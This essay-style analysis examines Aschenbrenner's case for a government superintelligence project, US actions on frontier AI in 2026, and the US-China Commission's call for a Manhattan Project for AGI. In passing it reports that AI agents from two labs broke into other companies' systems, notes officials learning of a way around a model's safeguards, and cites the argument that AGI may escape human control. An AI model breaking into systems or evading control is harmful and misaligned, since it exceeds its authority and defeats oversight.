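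Aschenbrenner points out that the US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power. Americans guard against this with elections, courts, the constitution and generals who would refuse an illegal order, not by letting private companies keep their own nuclear arsenals. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, who trusted long-tested institutions over new designs. On this view, the radical proposal is to leave superintelligence with private companies and hope that their chief executives turn out to be benevolent dictators.

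Aschenbrenner shares Eisenhower's fear of a technical elite, but his remedy is to put that elite under government command. His argument is serious, and people who dislike the idea of The Project still need to answer it.

The weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument is its reliance on the generals. If AI lets a company's chief executive do without employees, it also lets a president do without soldiers and officials, whose ability to refuse orders is one of the main limits on a president's power. Aschenbrenner expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s and to need replacing, and its replacement may include far fewer people who could refuse. The institutions he trusts have lasted two centuries, but they have never had to work without those people. A president who wanted to abuse superintelligence would also start with lawful authority over the armed forces, which no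 company's chief executive has.

Builders could train the AI to refuse illegal orders. That would help, but somebody has to decide which orders count as illegal, and in a single government project that person would work for the people the AI is supposed to restrain.

The number of projects matters too. A chief executive who tried to seize power today would face the army, the courts and several other labs with comparable AI. A merger would remove the rival labs and put their technology on the same side as the army. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors call rough, finds it very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommends working to improve whichever arrangement emerges rather than pushing for a single project.

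Aschenbrenner has a partial reply, since he wants Congress involved and thinks allies would provide further checks. But he says hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate, and he does not work it out either. That is a large gap, because better checks are his main reason for preferring the state.

His comparison with nuclear weapons raises another difficulty. Private companies make components for those weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner concedes that his version of The Project is "unprecedentedly privatized" by that standard. If the labs became contractors like Lockheed, officials would still depend on the labs' experts, the kind of scientific-technological elite Eisenhower warned about, to tell them what the system could do and whether it was safe.

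Aschenbrenner makes a convincing case that no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence, but that doesn't mean a single organization should have all of it. A law that gave the government power over several competing labs, with courts to review how it used that power, would deal with the risk of a rogue executive without concentrating superintelligence in one organization that a rogue president could seize.

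### Theft

A lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks the labs' security is so poor that China could promptly steal a finished superintelligence, and that no private company could keep Chinese intelligence out if stealing the weights became China's top priority. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centers. He writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to require a government project.

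Gladstone agrees about the danger. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, says China has almost certainly penetrated all of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general models. But Gladstone spent a year studying how to set up and secure a national project, and it warns that this would not be easy either.

Putting everything in one place creates a single target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even much more modest plans to collect sensitive details of AI models in federal systems could attract attackers. The government can also help without taking over. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could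 include sharing information, testing systems jointly and providing technical support.

Help of that kind may not be enough. Tight security slows research and drives away staff, so a company that volunteers for it loses ground to one that doesn't. That is a good reason to make it compulsory, and security is probably Aschenbrenner's strongest reason for wanting the state involved. But mandatory security rules for every frontier lab would also solve this problem.

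### Safety decisions under pressure

Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI takes over AI research and improves extremely fast. He argues that competing companies would be tempted to race through it, while a merged project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to proceed more carefully.

Aschenbrenner gives the example of deciding whether to delay the next system by three months. Its test results look ambiguous, and the delay would give its builders more confidence that it is safe, but new intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation would be too slow and the situation would be more like fighting a war.

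The example is good, but it doesn't obviously favor the government. The official in charge would be under the same pressure to hurry as a chief executive, but from a foreign power rather than a business rival. Aschenbrenner wants The Project to build AGI fast and to put the economy on a wartime footing, and an organization with those orders may find it hard to stop for three months. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against a Western race to AGI, argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If so, the AGI wouldn't obey even a sound chain of command.

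Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he considers the startups worse. A merger would at least end the race among American companies. That is a real advantage, which competing labs could match only with an agreement they couldn't easily break.

### The rest of the world

Aschenbrenner's last reason is that the United States needs a clear lead to get through the first years of superintelligence, and then a nonproliferation regime to keep the technology from Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorists. One of his models is Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects would share the peaceful benefits, and the United States would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

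Those countries would have to trust the promise for as long as America stayed ahead. Aschenbrenner doesn't make that easier by writing that the free world's "very survival" depends on the race, because a rival that hears Washington talk like this has a reason to start its own project. The usual objection to describing a technology as a matter of national survival is that the language helps cause the race it describes. The danger could still be real, but it matters a great deal whether China was racing before the Americans began to say so.

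An international project would involve more countries from the start. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives arguments for and against such a project and a preferred design, though its author calls the paper a work in progress.

### What the government did in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On June 2 Trump signed an order on government access to frontier models before their release. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. It calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs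 business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also states that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models by using export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign countries. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter it received on June 12 barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

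Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the letter gave no details. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find them too, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. The department dropped the restriction on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on July 1, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

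Next, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners instead of the public. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch around July 8.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more conservative position. Just Security had pointed out that the president could not create a mandatory permit system without congressional authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls gave the administration much of the same power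 without a new law.

These events support Aschenbrenner's forecast that the government would not leave the most powerful AI to startups. They fit less well with his argument about the chain of command. He trusts the state because of its laws, courts and open institutions, but the government shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people with a letter that, by Anthropic's account, gave no explanation. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

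Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence of anything like that, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order against Anthropic had more to do with the feud over military uses of Claude than with fear of the model. This is hard to check while the government keeps its reasons secret, and the secrecy is a problem even if the reasons were good.

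Aschenbrenner could answer that a formal project, with money from Congress and leaders confirmed by the Senate, would be more accountable than this, and he would probably be right. But he expects the government to step in late and in a hurry, so it will tend to use whatever powers it already has.

The June order was also awkward for Aschenbrenner's proposed alliance. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test its safeguards. The order's ban on all foreign nationals covers British testers too, whereas the 1943 Quebec Agreement gave Britain better terms on atomic research. Conner lists sharing models with foreign governments among the questions the secret framework leaves open.

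### From control to self-policing

By September the government's approach looked softer. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, more or less the kind of alarming demonstration Aschenbrenner had predicted. On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

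That is nearly the reverse of a chain of command, since the people Aschenbrenner wants to put under orders are promising to supervise themselves. They also have some influence over the president who would give the orders. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The report does not connect the gift to any decision, but bringing the labs closer to the White House gives their executives more reason to make such gifts.

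On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force coordinates federal policy and consults companies, consumers and religious groups. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy sounds a lot like The Project, but there is no sign that the force will build anything. Clayton's Senate confirmation hearing in July was for his intelligence job, so senators had no chance to judge him for this one.

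Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the government are easier to check than his forecasts about the technology, most of which have later dates.

| Forecast | Expected date | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington turns somber and asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly right. The US-China Commission proposed one in 2024, and officials intervened in June 2026, but the White House remained publicly optimistic |
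| The leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily | By 2028 | No merger. Six companies signed a common accord and still compete |
| The core research team moves to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of it |
| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence exists | By 2030 | Not yet due |

So far the government has gained a say over when labs release their most powerful models and who may use them. It does not own the labs, direct their research or command the AI they use internally, and Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of a coup lies in that internal AI. The government came closest to this kind of control in the June letter, when it told a company which of its own employees could use its best models. Congress has not provided the trillions he expected, and the June order relies on existing budgets.

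Aschenbrenner assumes that frightened voters and officials will demand a crash program to build superintelligence first, but they could just as easily demand that nobody build it yet. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development.

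## The US-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a congressional panel called the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended something that sounds a lot like The Project. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate pick its twelve members, who hold hearings and publish an annual report. The Commission can't fund programs or give orders, but it can send Congress proposals that appointees of both parties have already approved. Those proposals tend to be hawkish, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint.

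### What the Commission asked for

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, published on November 19, 2024, makes 32 recommendations. The first is for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

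A system that equaled people would meet the first of these targets, while the second is close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence. Because the definition includes both, the people running such a program would have trouble telling when it was finished.

The Commission recommends two steps. First, Congress would give the executive branch money and "broad multiyear contracting authority" to hire leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, so a company that builds a data center for the government risks losing its customer before the building is finished. A multiyear contract reduces that risk but gives Congress fewer chances to change its mind. Second, the defense secretary would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in defense procurement.

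The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, which agency would run the program, or who would own the finished system. It also doesn't cover safety, including what to do if the builders can't control the system. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and said, "We sort of left that to the executive branch."

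Kuiken defended this by saying that the Manhattan Project was also a set of contracts with industry. He is partly right. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because it didn't want to look like a war profiteer. But an Army general ran the whole effort, and the government owned the plants and the bombs. The Commission recommends contracts with industry without a general in charge of the project.

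All twelve members voted for the report, but they were voting on the whole document, so this doesn't prove that each of them was enthusiastic about AGI. One member, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, according to *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024). He had co-chaired the hearing on emerging technologies that the report's AI chapter draws on. Palantir could expect to benefit from a large program, so his two roles deserved attention. But the proposal was Kuiken's, and the other members had their own reasons for supporting it.

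### How a DX rating works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Most military orders carry a DO rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. A DX rating outranks both, and the Pentagon's leaders reserve it for a few urgent programs. In 2007 they gave it to the armored trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order and must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the priority extends down to component makers.

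Suppose a factory can build only ten large transformers by June and has promised all ten to an electric utility. A data center company working for the AGI program then places a DX order for eight, also due in June. Because the factory can't meet both orders, it must fill the DX order first, so the utility gets two transformers on time and waits for the other eight. The DX rating moves the shortage from the data center to the utility without increasing the supply of transformers.

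The effect on AI chips would be smaller than it sounds. Nvidia would have to serve the program before its commercial customers, but its biggest customers are the cloud companies and labs that the program would be paying, so much of the effect would be to move chips from a company's commercial work to its government work. An American priority rating also can't compel a factory in Taiwan. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, points out that almost all the advanced chips Nvidia and AMD design come from TSMC in Taiwan.

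The phrase "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover almost anything from chips to cooling pumps. DX orders have no priority over one another, so the rating becomes less useful as more orders carry it. If a large part of the country's demand for electrical equipment had top priority, the weapons programs that already hold DX ratings would no longer be served ahead of it.

### Was China racing to AGI?

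Helberg told Reuters on the day the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". The report doesn't support that claim, since it mentions AGI only in recommending that the United States build it.

Much of the AI chapter's material on China describes a country that was behind. The United States led in advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and AI models. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and Alibaba's chairman said Chinese firms trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years. Beijing also made companies test their chatbots on at least 20,000 questions to make sure the answers were politically safe, a requirement that fits poorly with a race to build AI.

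The chapter's best evidence for the Commission's view is that China has run crash programs before, including the one that gave it an atomic bomb in 1964, and that in 2017 it adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. But leading an industry is a different goal from building a machine that outperforms the best human minds at everything. The chapter also mentions a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The mistake is small, but it lowers confidence in a report whose main recommendation is a crash program in AI.

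The commission's call reminded critics of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though the United States actually had more.

Kuiken defended the proposal by arguing that the country shouldn't wait for proof. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency. In January 2025, two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the leading American models despite US limits on chip exports.

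DeepSeek's success supports Kuiken's view of China's abilities, but it provides little evidence about the government's aims. His argument is also too broad, because if a lack of evidence is no reason to hold back, the same reasoning would justify a crash program in any technology that an adversary might secretly be pursuing.

The evidence since then mostly points away from a state race to AGI. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the Commission itself, describes a Chinese strategy of giving away models and spreading AI through factories and public services. Luong explains that the term in Chinese documents often translated as "artificial general intelligence" means broadly capable AI and doesn't imply a machine equal to a human mind, so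 Americans reading a translation could easily think the original describes a race to AGI when it doesn't.

China's spending doesn't look like a sprint either. Luong cites estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America's higher estimate put China's total at up to $98 billion.

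None of this is conclusive, and Luong leaves open whether China prefers its strategy or adopted it because export controls left it short of chips. Some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is the goal, and Alibaba's chief executive talked about superintelligence in 2025. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified at the same hearing as Chan that China wants to overtake the United States by 2030 but lacks the money, talent and chips to do it fairly, and so resorts to theft. Even this hawkish account describes China as a fast follower. That is a good reason to guard American model weights, but a much weaker reason to start a crash program, which would give China more to steal.

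### Would a race provoke an attack?

Two works from 2025 argue that the program would be dangerous even if it went well. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want to race:

1. The first country to build superintelligence could gain a military lead that nobody else could undo.
2. If American officials can work this out, so can officials in Beijing.
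3. Beijing would then see an American victory as a threat to its survival, whatever Washington promised to do with it.
4. Its last good chance to prevent that would come before the Americans finished, so the temptation to sabotage the program or start a war would grow as they got closer.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the greater the advantage superintelligence promises, the more dangerous it is for a country to be seen pursuing it. They think the US and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a race could end in a war or in a machine that neither government controls. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma each would rather hold back if it can be confident that the other is holding back too. If they are right, Washington should be developing ways to verify what China is doing.

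Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are harder to dismiss as doves, since Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded Scale AI, which has worked for the Pentagon. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they object that a Manhattan Project for AGI depends on rivals not interfering. The original project could be hidden in the desert, but a giant data center gives off heat and uses a lot of power, so satellites can find it. They expect a worried rival to start by spying, then covertly sabotage the work through hackers or insiders, and bomb the buildings only as a last resort. They think this threat already deters any one country from seeking dominance, an arrangement they call MAIM, a play on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still want America to compete hard, for instance by making more of its own AI chips.

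The Commission's wording invites the objection that its program would alarm rivals. A quiet increase in government contracts for AI might not alarm anyone, but a rival could hardly mistake the aim of an official program for "racing to and acquiring" a machine smarter than everyone. Private labs could provoke the same fear if they got close to superintelligence on their own, but the program would also make the American state's backing public.

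Kuiken responded to worries about AGI by saying he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week", though he conceded that there were risks along the way. His preference is reasonable if one of the two is certain to get AGI soon, but that is disputed. Hawks can also reply that China already steals American AI, so restraint would achieve nothing, and that China wouldn't dare bomb a data center in Texas because the United States would retaliate.

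The point about retaliation is strong, and it makes the worst outcomes less likely, but it also weakens the case for racing. If fear of nuclear retaliation would stop China from attacking a country on the verge of superintelligence, then China's own nuclear weapons might still protect it after America had superintelligence. The American lead would then be valuable but not decisive, and less worth taking large risks for. To keep the original argument, hawks have to say superintelligence would cancel out China's nuclear weapons, which would give China its strongest motive to act early.

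China's actual aims matter to both sides of this argument. If Beijing mostly sees AI as a way to make factories more productive, it has little reason to attack American data centers, and America has little reason to rush to build AGI.

### How good is the comparison?

The original Manhattan Project is a warning about racing on thin evidence. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). Nobody in Washington could be sure of that, so the decision to go ahead was defensible. But the project continued after Germany surrendered, and the lead it won lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own bomb in August 1949.

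The comparison also hides a difference in who decides how people use the technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that only the president can order the launch of American nuclear weapons, while the heads of AI companies decide when to release their models. She thinks the nuclear analogy is useful as a warning against leaving so much to one person. But a bomb does its damage when a government uses it, while anyone with access to an AI model can cause harm with it later. The Army never had to decide whether to sell the bomb to the public, but the companies in an AGI program would want to sell what they built, and the Commission doesn't say whether they could.

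Money is where the comparison breaks down most clearly. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP, according to a 2009 study by Deborah Stine for the Congressional Research Service. The American economy is now worth roughly $32 trillion a year, so the same share comes to:

0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year

Luong cites an early estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would spend more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. A government that matched the Manhattan Project's peak spending would therefore spend less than a third as much as these four companies. The comparison is rough, since some of the companies' spending pays for ordinary cloud services. But in 1943 the government had to pay for the bomb because no one else would.

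Another $128 billion would still make a difference, but perhaps not the one the Commission wants, because chips and power equipment are scarce and much of the money would go into bidding up their prices. A smaller sum could achieve more if it paid for things that investors neglect, such as protection against foreign spies, or safety research that doesn't lead to a product. The government could also use the money to gain influence over the companies, by requiring outside testing or its own approval before the finished system is released. The recommendation includes no such conditions, and without them the program would mostly subsidize work that the companies are already doing.

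Private money also makes the effort harder to stop. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that today's AI race differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy. Tooze, a historian, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that had signed multiyear contracts with the AI companies would have another reason to continue.

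### What followed

There is no public sign that Congress has created or funded the program. In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. In August 2026 senators drafted the U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026). The bill would require yearly reports on China's advanced AI capabilities, including the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies design, which would have been useful to the Commission before it recommended a race.

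The Commission's priorities have since shifted. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported that the Commission also called that year for a national effort to lead in quantum technology. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then the vice chair, told Reuters that the most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). He worried about the data that China collects from its factories and robots, which American companies can't scrape from the internet. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on data and another on the layers of technology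 that AI depends on.

The Manhattan Project slogan has caught on more than the program the Commission proposed. Gibbons recalls that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. In November 2025 Trump signed an order that created the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

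The Genesis Mission is a different kind of program, led by the Energy Department and meant to speed up scientific research with AI. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. That is about 4 percent of what one year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost today. Spreading the money over 278 projects is also nearly the opposite of racing to build one machine. It is a sensible way to pay for science when nobody knows which ideas will work, and it gives China much less reason to panic than a race would.

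By November 2026 some in Congress were worried about a different race, over whose models people use. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights were already in wide use across the American economy, and that China was spreading them to make other countries dependent on it. The committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The Chinese models are winning customers because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and a secret program to build AGI would not change that.
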